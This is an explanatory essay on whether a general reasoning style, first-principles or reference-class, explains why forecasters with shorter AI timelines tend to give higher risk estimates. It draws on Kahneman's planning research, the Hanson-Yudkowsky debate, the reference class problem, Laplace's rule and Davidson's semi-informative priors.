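# First-Principles and Reference-Class Reasoning as a Common Cause of AI Timeline and Risk Estimates

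## What is being claimed about how people reason about AI?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when AI systems will reach some high level of ability and how likely they are to do great harm. Answers to both questions vary a great deal. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) at 99%, while his fellow researcher Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). People who expect very capable AI sooner also tend to think it more dangerous, but the link is loose. Among the specialists who answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* in February 2026, those with earlier dates gave somewhat higher risks, with many exceptions.

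One explanation for the link between people's AI timelines and their risk estimates is a general habit of reasoning that has little to do with AI. Some people form expectations mainly from arguments about what would cause an event, while others ask how often similar events have happened before. If this habit is strong and pushes timeline and risk estimates in the same direction, it will cause a person's two estimates to match.

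### Two forecasters

Ruth and Martin are two imaginary forecasters. Ruth expects that by 2033 AI will be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs better and more cheaply than people, and she puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 20%. Martin expects the same ability around 2080 and puts the same risk at 0.4%.

Real people reason in both ways. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, described the two camps to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in October 2025. Those who expect slow change point out that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years. Electricity, radio, television, the computer and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them produced a visible jump in growth. Martin, like this camp, sees AI as the next such technology, and he suspects that any neat story of sudden change has left out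 the bottlenecks.

Ruth starts from a mechanism. More people try out more ideas, better ideas raise food production, and more food supports more people, so growth leads to more growth. If AI systems and robots could do everything needed to make more AI systems and robots, this process would no longer be limited by how fast the human population grows. She concludes that radical change could come early, and that people would have little time to correct mistakes once it began. She also knows that growth has changed before. By Cotra's rough figures, it was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so it need not stay at 2%. She and Martin disagree less about the historical record than about what it gives people reason to expect.

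### Timelines, risks and the level of AI

A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A *risk estimate* is the probability a person gives to AI causing a stated harm by a stated date. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a probability above 10% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Ruth's 20% is for extinction from any kind of AI by 2100. Converting either figure into the other requires further assumptions, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future and still survive.

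A date such as "AI by 2050" also needs a stated level of AI, since AI of some sort has existed for decades. The usual label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), does not specify one. The organizers of the 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including construction workers and barbers, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because robots seemed likely to take longer. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict, asked participants about "powerful AI", meaning systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. A forecaster could consistently give different dates for these two levels.

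People who share a definition of AGI can still disagree about its consequences. Cotra has noticed that some people accept that AGI may arrive in 2030 but still expect 2050 to differ from 2025 about as much as 2025 differed from 2000. She thinks the world of 2050 may well differ from today's as much as today's differs from the age of hunter-gatherers. Someone can therefore expect AGI early without estimating a high risk. The correlation between timelines and risk could be strong for one level of AI and weak for another, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about the correlation that doesn't specify the level.

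Martin reasons from *base rates*. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a set of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. For instance, to predict whether the World Health Organization will declare an emergency in the coming years, one can count its past declarations and project that rate forward. *Superforecasters*, generalists with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, rely heavily on such counts. They earned that record mostly on questions that resolved within two years.

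Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the risk from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, compares these figures. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially.

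*Object-level beliefs* are beliefs about AI itself, such as whether larger models will keep getting more capable or whether AI can take over the work of AI researchers. Other beliefs are about how to reason, such as how far to trust a detailed argument when similar arguments have failed before. People mix the two in conversation. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes at length an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and worried about AI more than most of the others. McCluskey recalled that many of them saw recent progress as the same hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. They held the object-level belief that current progress is hype, and they reached it by a way of reasoning, which was to distrust the latest claim because of decades of exaggerated ones.

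### The strong and the weak form

*Reasoning style* is a lasting tendency to trust one kind of evidence over another, whatever the subject. Ruth's style is first-principles reasoning, which means predicting an event from an argument or model of what would cause it. Martin's is reference-class reasoning, which means predicting an event from how often similar events have happened in similar situations. The hypothesis is that style is a *common cause* of timelines and risk estimates. A common cause influences two things and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, a hard winter raises heating bills and bursts pipes, so the two tend to occur together.

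The strong form of the hypothesis is that reasoning style explains the correlation better than any belief about AI does. A single object-level belief that explained more of the correlation than style does would refute it. If the strong form is right, watching Ruth weigh arguments against track records in medicine or economics would tell us more about why her two estimates fit together than asking what she thinks of larger models. The weak form is that style is one contributor among several. Almost any influence of style on both estimates would satisfy it, so the size of the influence matters more than its existence.

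Alexander observed that the tournament's experts and superforecasters used clear past data in much the same way where it existed, and reached similar answers. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or a catastrophe from AI. This fits either form of the hypothesis. People who share the facts but differ in reasoning style would show this pattern, but so would people who differ for almost any other reason, because thin data leave more room for disagreement. The observation is therefore a reason to test the hypothesis, but only weak evidence for it.

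Differences in reasoning style are easy to confuse with differences in worldview. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that disagreement about AI risk may reflect "fundamental worldview disagreements" that reach beyond AI. One of his examples is whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. A person who thinks it did may believe that the world is fragile. Someone could reach that belief by studying the mechanics of nuclear command or by counting near misses, so evidence that people hold different worldviews does not by itself show that they reason in different styles.

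### Three other ways to get the same pattern

Short AI timelines and high risk estimates could be correlated even if reasoning style affected neither. Short timelines may directly raise risk, a single belief about AI may both shorten people's timelines and raise their risk estimates, or the groups whose forecasts are compared may have formed in ways that produced the correlation.

Timelines directly affect estimates of risk by 2100. If a catastrophe requires AI of a certain level, its probability by 2100 is the chance that such AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it then causes the catastrophe before the century ends. Suppose Ruth gives 95% to its arrival in time. Her overall estimate of 20% then implies a risk of about 21% once it arrives. Suppose Martin, with his date of 2080, gives 60% to arrival by 2100. If he shared Ruth's view of the danger, his overall estimate would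 be about 13%. His actual estimate is 0.4%, which implies a risk after arrival of under 1%, about thirty times lower than hers. The deadline alone therefore explains very little of the gap between their overall estimates.

The time available to prepare could explain more. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, may need decades, and an early arrival would cut it short. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) analyzes the problem this way, considering how high the risk from superintelligent AI is at the start and how quickly alignment work would reduce it. Martin could believe that 47 more years of this work would make the systems safe. Alexander grants that an earlier arrival might raise the risk in this way, but he would be surprised if people who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4% were thinking about such arguments.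 He is guessing at their reasoning, but the guess is plausible, because a forecaster who sees little danger to begin with has little reason to consider how many years are available to avert it.

A single belief, rather than a style of reasoning, could explain both timeline and risk estimates. Cotra finds that people's views on AI risk closely track how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. Someone who thinks AI will soon automate AI research will expect the highest levels of ability to follow quickly, which shortens their timeline. They will also expect a short interval, perhaps a year or less in Cotra's view, between that automation and systems too powerful to control, which raises their risk estimate. Ruth and Martin might weigh evidence in exactly the same way and differ only on how soon AI research will be automated.

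This explanation can also overlap with the one based on reasoning style. Ruth may believe in the speed-up because she trusts mechanisms, and Martin may doubt it because he trusts growth records. Style would then affect both estimates through the belief, and a survey showing that the belief predicts both estimates would be consistent with either explanation. Distinguishing them requires evidence about how the same people reason on subjects other than AI.

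Selection is less visible because it can produce a correlation between timelines and risk estimates even if no individual links them in their thinking. The estimates might be unrelated among AI safety researchers, and also among generalist forecasters. But if people enter AI safety mainly because they think AI is both near and dangerous, the researchers will on average give shorter timelines and higher risk estimates than the generalists. Pooling the two groups will then show that short timelines go with high risk.

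There is some evidence of this kind of selection. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk, his friends and colleagues, are "*heavily* selected" for concern, and he expects this to affect his judgment in ways he cannot fully correct. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general may be the most likely to study them and become experts, while there is no obvious reason why excessive optimists would be drawn to forecasting tournaments. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants because they disagreed strongly about the risk. Comparing the two groups can help explain their disagreement, but it cannot show how common that disagreement is.

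### What depends on the answer

If the same style of reasoning led Ruth to predict both an early arrival and a high risk, her predictions are closer to one warning than to two independent ones, and a flaw in that style would make both less reliable. Adding more forecasters who reason like Ruth would help less than their number suggests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same worry about formal models of AI progress. Models that use the "inside view", an older name for reasoning from the particulars of a case, may have correlated errors, and a model that draws on base rates from the history of technology can be used to check them.

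A common cause is not in itself an error. If Ruth's reasoning style is reliable, it improves both of her estimates, and accurate timelines would be some reason to trust her on risk. If short timelines instead raise risk directly, the two estimates are linked for a good reason, and Ruth should lower her risk estimate if AI progress stalls. If both estimates rest on a belief about automated research, they are only as sound as that belief, which can be tested against evidence. If selection produced the correlation, we can't infer from it how Ruth's two estimates depend on each other.

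The answer also affects whether people can settle the dispute by arguing about AI. If Ruth and Martin disagree because of a belief about AI that shapes both their timeline and risk estimates, they can look for measurements that would change it, such as how much faster AI research goes once AI does more of it. If they disagree because they reason differently, the same measurement may not change either person's mind. Ruth will fit it into her mechanism, and Martin will recall other technologies that looked just as impressive at the same stage. They would then make more progress by discussing when a good argument should outweigh a long record, which isn't a question about AI.

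Alexander's own response to the tournament drew on both kinds of consideration. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%, far above the typical answer of either the experts or the superforecasters. He learned nothing new about the technology from their numbers. But he wished that people who reject expert opinion on vaccines or the moon landing would defer to it, and he saw that consistency might require the same of him. He lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25%. He went no lower because he thought the other superforecasters' arguments about AI, as McCluskey reported them, were bad.

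## What separates first-principles from reference-class reasoning?

The contrast between Ruth and Martin comes from research on how people plan their own work. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team would need to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team's resources and potential slightly below average. The team set the forecast aside and finished about eight years later.

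Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used the story to separate two kinds of forecast. An inside view is based on the plan, obstacles and likely course of the case at hand, while an outside view ignores these details and uses the statistics of similar cases. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman wrote that the expert was Seymour Fox, then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. Fox already knew the record when he wrote down his own guess, yet it fell between 18 and 30 months like everyone else's. He gave both forecasts in the same meeting, in answer to different questions.

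*From Nobel Prize to project management* traces the use of reference classes in project planning to work that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Experiments on everyday tasks support the practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, recounts two of them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they correctly said one day before the deadline. In the other, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so thinking about the details made the forecasts worse.

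Kahneman and Lovallo described a mistake that planners in general tend to make, Fox included. The hypothesis about AI requires some people to lean consistently one way and others the other way, and none of this research studied differences between people. The direction of the mistake also only partly fits the hypothesis. Planners who take an inside view expect to finish too early and underrate the chance of failure, whereas Ruth expects AI early but rates the danger high. The planning research may be a reason to doubt her date, but it gives no reason to expect people who reason from mechanisms to see more danger.

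### A debate about an event with no precedent

The economist Robin Hanson applied the outside view to AI in June 2008. In *Outside View of Singularity* he looked for past occasions when growth had suddenly shifted to a faster rate, and he found perhaps four: the appearance of animal brains, of humans, of farming and of industry. He concluded that another shift was perhaps overdue, after which the doubling time would be a week to a month. He did not expect a single AI in somebody's basement to take over the world, because the first movers' advantage had shrunk with each shift. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe.

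Hanson used a reference class, and his forecast is far stranger than Martin's. Martin looks at a long stretch of steady growth, while Hanson looked at the changes from one growth rate to the next. He also reasoned about causes, explaining that early movers had gained less each time because people now share information more easily and distant economies depend more on one another.

In November of that year the two men debated the question at length on a blog. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepted the outside view for tasks where each case resembles the last and unforeseen trouble is common. He also agreed that engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one, because each part behaves predictably. He thought a self-improving AI fit neither description, because nobody could predict its parts precisely and the forces behind progress would have changed.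 For such events he recommended a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only when the arguments strongly favor one side.

His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He would not have bet against someone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers had produced that trend. He argued that progress should speed up if minds that ran a million times faster took over their work, but he declined to say by how much. In this cautious form, first-principles reasoning gives a direction but no date. To get to 2033, Ruth needs something more, usually a trend.

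Both men admitted that their methods were shaky. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth shifts did not continue, and Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky wondered how well reasoning about causes had worked in the past when it contradicted an extrapolated trend, and he had trouble thinking of a single case.

By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson guessed that emulations of human brains would come first, in roughly two to six decades. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded system would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He attributed the gap to the concepts each relied on and how far each trusted his own analysis.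 If he was right, their different ways of reasoning affected their estimates of a sudden takeover much more than their views on whether machine intelligence would arrive within the century. A common cause should affect both timeline and risk estimates, so this case is evidence against one, but weak evidence because it involves only two people.

### Choosing what counts as similar

Other people could answer Hanson with their own reference classes, which Yudkowsky called playing "reference class tennis". One participant on the forum LessWrong had grouped belief in a coming singularity with all other beliefs that a new world is about to begin, and claimed that none of these had ever come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose a class with only two earlier members, the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. The LessWrong participant's class implies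 that nothing will happen, Hanson's that the economy will speed up, and Yudkowsky's that almost everything will change. Yudkowsky observed that whatever happened, people could say afterwards that it had resembled the matching class and not the others.

The same case can belong to several reference classes that give different probabilities, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose 70% of sixty-year-olds live to eighty, compared with 50% of those who smoke and 85% of those who run regularly. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs belongs to all three classes, and each gives her a different chance. A forecaster could narrow the class to smokers who run, but it may contain few people, and her diet or how long her parents lived might matter too. The frequencies alone do not determine which features matter. To decide, a doctor would consider what smoking and running do to the heart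 and lungs, which takes a judgment about mechanism.

Many philosophers regard the reference class problem as fatal to the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the rival theories also face versions of it, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Ruth therefore still faces the problem even though she doesn't count cases. When she gives 20% to human extinction from AI, she too has classified that event in some way, and a different classification might have led her to a different number.

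According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across many individual predictions made at once, but they cannot solve it for any single case. The tools could therefore help a hospital that predicts survival for thousands of patients, but they cannot solve the problem for a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because that is a single event.

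In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that the issue is whether the details it keeps are useful for the purpose. A hammer is similar to a mask for someone decorating a wall, but not for someone packing a toolbox. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's outside view rested on an inside view. He thought that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the one word "singularity" nearly settled the argument. Hanson defended his categories by saying they came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases over decades. He had said earlier in the debate that Yudkowsky relied on categories he had worked out for himself.

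Yudkowsky was right that choosing a reference class requires a view about causes, but how much the forecast depends on that view varies greatly. Fox only had to judge that other curriculum teams ran into the same sort of trouble as his own. He did not need to know what the trouble was, and he could take the numbers from their record. A forecast based on four growth shifts spread over 600 million years depends mostly on the decision to treat them as the same kind of event. Hanson himself came to describe inside and outside views as a continuum. Toward the outside end, people use surface features that many others have found informative, while toward the inside end they use less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference.

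### One argument or many perspectives

Long chains of inference also raise the question of how far to trust any single line of thought. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that "foxes", experts who draw on many smaller ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most events by one big idea. Foxes often favor base rates, but someone can also use a reference class as a hedgehog would, by expecting every new technology to disappoint solely because most earlier ones did.

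In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, distinguished two ways of reasoning and acknowledged that the distinction was closely related to Tetlock's idea of foxes. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the question from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against one another, giving little weight to an uncertain perspective, however dramatic its conclusion.

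Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. She halves the vaccine figure twice, for doubts about the evidence and the organization. She cuts the space figure by 95% because it is speculative, then by a further 75%, 80% and 95% for the organization's competence, the opinion of experts and the weaker record of such charities. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original figure. The space charity still comes out ahead if its unadjusted figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and a guess about how many people might one day live in space can easily make it that large. The cluster thinker considers the same facts but chooses the vaccines, because she does not let one shaky estimate outweigh several solid ones.

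Sequence thinkers and cluster thinkers both consult experts and track records. They differ in whether they let a single large number decide the matter, which is not the same as the difference between Ruth and Martin. Karnofsky's model of a sequence thinker is Hanson, in his argument for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten propositions and gave each a probability of 50 to 80%, which multiply to somewhere between 0.1% and 11%. If one of them deserved a probability of one in 100,000, the product would fall to about one in a million at best. Hanson had built this long argument about cryonics even though, on AI, he recommended an outside view and warned that errors accumulate when people reason about details. A person's reasoning style should stay the same from one subject to the next, but in this case Hanson's did not. Karnofsky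 also switches deliberately, using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

Cluster thinking often comes with what GiveWell calls "regression to normality", the principle that the stranger an argument's implications are, the stronger the argument must be. Karnofsky denies that cluster thinking turns uncertain probabilities into very low ones, so on his account it need not lead to an estimate like Martin's 0.4%. It limits how much a shaky argument can affect a decision, and a person can make that decision without settling on a probability. A cluster thinker could put the risk from AI at 10% and still refuse to change careers because of it.

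### What people mean by "outside view"

By 2021, people who discussed AI were using "outside view" for many different practices. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed the ones he remembered hearing under that name in hundreds of conversations. Some people counted similar events, extended a trend, averaged the results of several methods, or adjusted an estimate to offset a bias. Others deferred to a large group, such as surveyed experts or market traders. Some doubted claims about AI because they sounded like science fiction, or called an event unlikely "on priors" when they had only their intuition to go on.

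His list for "inside view" was just as mixed. It included building a model of any kind, knowing the subject well, imagining a scenario in detail and deferring to a few trusted people. Both lists included trend extrapolation and Cotra's model of AI timelines. People called trend extrapolation an inside view when it came with an argument for extending that particular trend.

Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. Research had shown that people can correct certain errors by looking at similar cases, and he objected mainly that people were citing this research to support practices it had never examined. For example, someone who thinks the AI safety community attracts people with short timelines might move their own estimate later and call this the outside view. But they choose the size of the shift by intuition, and they have not considered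 biases in the other direction. The experiment with the students does not support this method, because the students there made the better estimate by recalling when they had finished earlier work. Kokotajlo thought every practice on both lists was useful in some cases, but he wanted people to drop the two umbrella terms and name the practice they meant.

Some readers thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and recommended asking speakers what they mean. Another reader kept both terms because they seemed to mark a real difference. This reader said that people using the practices on the outside list look for patterns and treat them as evidence, in a broadly statistical way, while people using those on the inside list look for mechanisms and think about causes. The reader added that this didn't make either kind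 better or more scientific. Kokotajlo allowed that the items on each list might have something in common, but he saw no good evidence that it mattered for how well people reason.

Both sides may be right, because counting events, extending curves and deferring to crowds could all be ways of using patterns and still deserve very different amounts of trust. The claim about timelines and risk depends on whether people who favor one of these practices also tend to favor the others, which neither side examined.

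### Five separate questions

Asking five questions about a forecaster is more informative than asking which view they take. How far do they trust a long argument? How much weight do they give to frequencies? Will they extend a trend? Do they defer to other people? Do they demand more evidence for a strange conclusion?

Real forecasters combine answers to these questions in ways that a single scale would not predict, though Ruth and Martin mostly fit one. In 2008 Hanson relied on past events, and he accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades away. Yet he readily believed that an economy could double every month. Yudkowsky trusted causal arguments, but not extrapolations from before a change in causes to after it. He also distrusted dismissing ideas because they sound absurd. He remarked that anyone who had watched the first self-copying molecule appear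 would have thought the idea of a squirrel insane.

The five habits need not push timelines and risk estimates in the same direction either. A prior against strange conclusions is the most promising candidate for a common cause. AGI within ten years and human extinction both sound strange, so someone who distrusts strange conclusions will tend to give a late date and a low risk without examining either closely. But an early arrival sounded much stranger in 2008 than it does now that large companies announce it as their goal, while extinction sounds nearly as strange as it did then. The habit may therefore affect risk estimates more than timelines today.

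The effect of deference depends on whom a person defers to. In the 2022 tournament, deferring to the AI experts would have given a risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as deferring to the superforecasters. Relying on frequencies can lead to Martin's slow growth or Hanson's sudden acceleration, depending on the reference class. Trusting long arguments makes a person easier to persuade that AI will be catastrophic, but also that a particular safeguard will work.

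Trust in trends is the hardest of the five to classify. A person who extends a curve relies on past data and need not know why the curve rises. But the data are successive values of one quantity, not outcomes of separate cases, so there is no frequency to count. The forecaster also has to choose which curve to extend and how far back to start. Martin extends the steady growth of the past 150 years, and Ruth extends the much longer acceleration that led up to it. Both can claim to follow the data, but to defend their choices they have to say what drives growth, which is reasoning from first principles.

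### Four hard cases

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, has grown rapidly for years. Extending that trend to 2030 is trend extrapolation. To get a date for AGI from it, a forecaster must also claim that some particular amount of compute is enough. Since there are no past cases of AGI to count, that claim has to come from an argument, such as a comparison with the human brain. Cotra's model combines a compute trend with an argument of this sort, which helps explain why it is on both of Kokotajlo's lists. Two people who accept the same trend can still give dates decades apart because they disagree about how much compute is enough, which is the first-principles part of the forecast.

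People who worry about AI often warn that a more intelligent newcomer could do to us what humans have done to the many species they wiped out or pushed to the margins. The newcomer was human in every case, so these cases include only one arrival of a species as intelligent as ours. Kokotajlo would call the comparison an analogy, which he describes as a reference class with lower standards, where the cases can be few and the similarities weak. Much of its force probably comes from a mechanism, namely that intelligence gives power over the less intelligent even without hostility. The example therefore belongs mostly with first-principles reasoning. It would become reference-class reasoning if someone worked out what share of large mammals survived the arrival of humans on each continent and based a risk estimate on that share. Martin could still object that AI belongs with technologies and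 not with species, and the estimate would not resolve that objection.

Estimating a risk by multiplying probabilities takes first-principles reasoning to work out which steps would lead to the outcome, but the probabilities themselves can come from any source. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI multiplies probabilities that he supports mostly with arguments. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants also multiply probabilities, but they take many of them from records of how often pumps and valves fail. People who favor this method do not necessarily reach high estimates. Each added step lowers the product, so a skeptic who keeps finding further conditions for a catastrophe can reach a very small number.

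Taking a date from an expert survey is neither first-principles nor reference-class reasoning, because the forecaster hasn't worked out a mechanism or counted similar events. Kokotajlo lists deferring to many people as an outside view and deferring to a trusted few as an inside view, although the forecaster does much the same thing in both cases. Deference becomes reference-class reasoning only if it rests on how often such experts have been right before. Otherwise the forecaster inherits whatever reasoning the experts used. If the forecaster adopts both the experts' typical date for AGI and their typical risk of extinction, those estimates will be only as consistent with each other as the experts' own were. The forecaster's own way of weighing evidence will have affected only the choice of whom to ask.

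## How do reference classes yield dates and risks?

To reason from base rates, Martin needs a class of similar cases and a rule that turns their record into a probability. Usually the rule is division. If a river flooded in 5 of the last 100 years, he puts the chance of a flood next year at about 5%. Division doesn't work for human-level AI or human extinction because neither has happened, so the result would be zero even though events that have never happened can still occur.

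### A rule for events that have not happened yet

A forecaster can begin by admitting that she doesn't know how often the event tends to occur. Call its unknown yearly rate λ. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing the data, and hers is uniform, meaning that she treats every rate as equally likely. She then learns that T years have passed without the event. At rate λ, the chance of such a quiet stretch is e^(−λT), which is tiny when λ is large, so high rates lose most of their weight. Once she rescales the weights to add up to one, the weight on each rate is T·e^(−λT). The chance of another t quiet years is the average of e^(−λt) under those weights, with λ running from zero to infinity:

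∫ T·e^(−λT) · e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

The chance that the event happens in the next t years is the remainder, t/(T + t). After ten years without the event, the chance is one in two for the next ten years and one in eleven for the next year.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive this formula from Laplace's rule of succession. That rule gives the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(n + 2) after S successes in n trials, as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure. In their example, two seismologists have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake and want the chance of one in the next decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 1/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. The answer shouldn't depend on how finely they divide the time. As the trials get shorter, it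 approaches 1/2, which is t/(T + t) with both periods equal to ten years.

The formula needs only two numbers, so it is easy to apply to the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the chance of extinction by 2100 is 74/300,074, or about 0.025%. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so it has gone 70 years without producing human-level AI. The chance that it succeeds by 2100 is therefore 74/144, or about 51%.

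A person who used this rule for everything would put the chance of extinction at one in 4,000 and still think human-level AI slightly more likely than not this century. Her low risk estimate would not depend on a belief that AI is far off, because the two estimates come from separate records, one more than 4,000 times as long as the other. Counting past cases therefore does not by itself tie timelines to risk estimates.

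### What the two calculations leave out

Our species' survival record is good evidence about natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. At one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, and at one in 87,000 it would be about 10%. People can only observe a past in which humanity survived, which might make that past seem safer than it was, but Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues judged this unlikely to affect their bounds.

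None of those years contained human-level AI. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, includes among its concerns powerful weapons and accidents that new technology makes possible, and almost all of the survival record predates both. If human-level AI has a 51% chance of arriving by 2100, the low figure of 0.025% for the total chance of extinction assumes that the risk once such AI arrives is at most about 0.05%, though the record contains no observation of that risk.

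Starting the count later doesn't help much. Counting from 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, gives 81 years of survival and a 48% chance of extinction by 2100, which hardly anyone believes. Counting from the arrival of human-level AI gives a record of zero years, and the formula returns 100% for any period. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives too high a probability when the record is short and there was already reason to expect a long wait.

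The 51% estimate for human-level AI could be too low or too high. In a LessWrong discussion, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, one participant objected that the rule treats each year as independent, although technology presumably improves and makes success more likely over time. That would make 51% too low. It could be too high because the uniform prior is very optimistic about new projects. Applied with yearly trials, Laplace's rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. The calculation also doesn't account for what AI systems can do, so the result would still be 51% if no system in 2026 could write a sentence.

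### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the fullest attempt to repair Laplace's rule. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule, applied to the years up to 2020, gives 20%.

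His main correction is to replace the 50% for the first year with a lower *first-trial probability*, which reflects how hard the problem looked before anyone had tried it. In the version he mostly uses, a first-trial probability of 1/N amounts to adding N − 1 years of failure to the record, so the chance of success in the next t years becomes t/(T + N − 1 + t). With N at 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/(64 + 299 + 16), or 4.2%. The same adjustment lowers the chance for 2026 to 2100 from 51% to about 17%.

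Davidson gets the first-trial probability from four reference classes:

- The class he finds most informative consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because a list of successes omits the failures, his conservative reading is a 25% chance within a century of effort, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300.
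- The second class is high-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If he gave each of them a high yearly chance, he would have to expect several to transform the world every decade, so he sets a ceiling of 1/100.
- Technologies that transformed work and society form the third class. He assumes there have been two, which gives a ceiling of 1/130.
- The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about one in 170 per year. It has the best data, but he thinks it the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

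He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and calls each of these arguments fairly weak. A reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

A "trial" can be a unit of research effort or computing power instead of a year. If progress comes from research effort, a better unit is each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put in. AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, against roughly 4% for American research as a whole, so AI was getting through its trials unusually fast. Counting trials this way raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. If progress comes from computing power, the unit is each 1% increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop an AI system, and the estimate rises to 15%. The 15% estimate depends on forecasts of spending. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training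 run would cost $100 million by 2036. That looks far too low, since Astral Codex Ten cited a leak in 2023 that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

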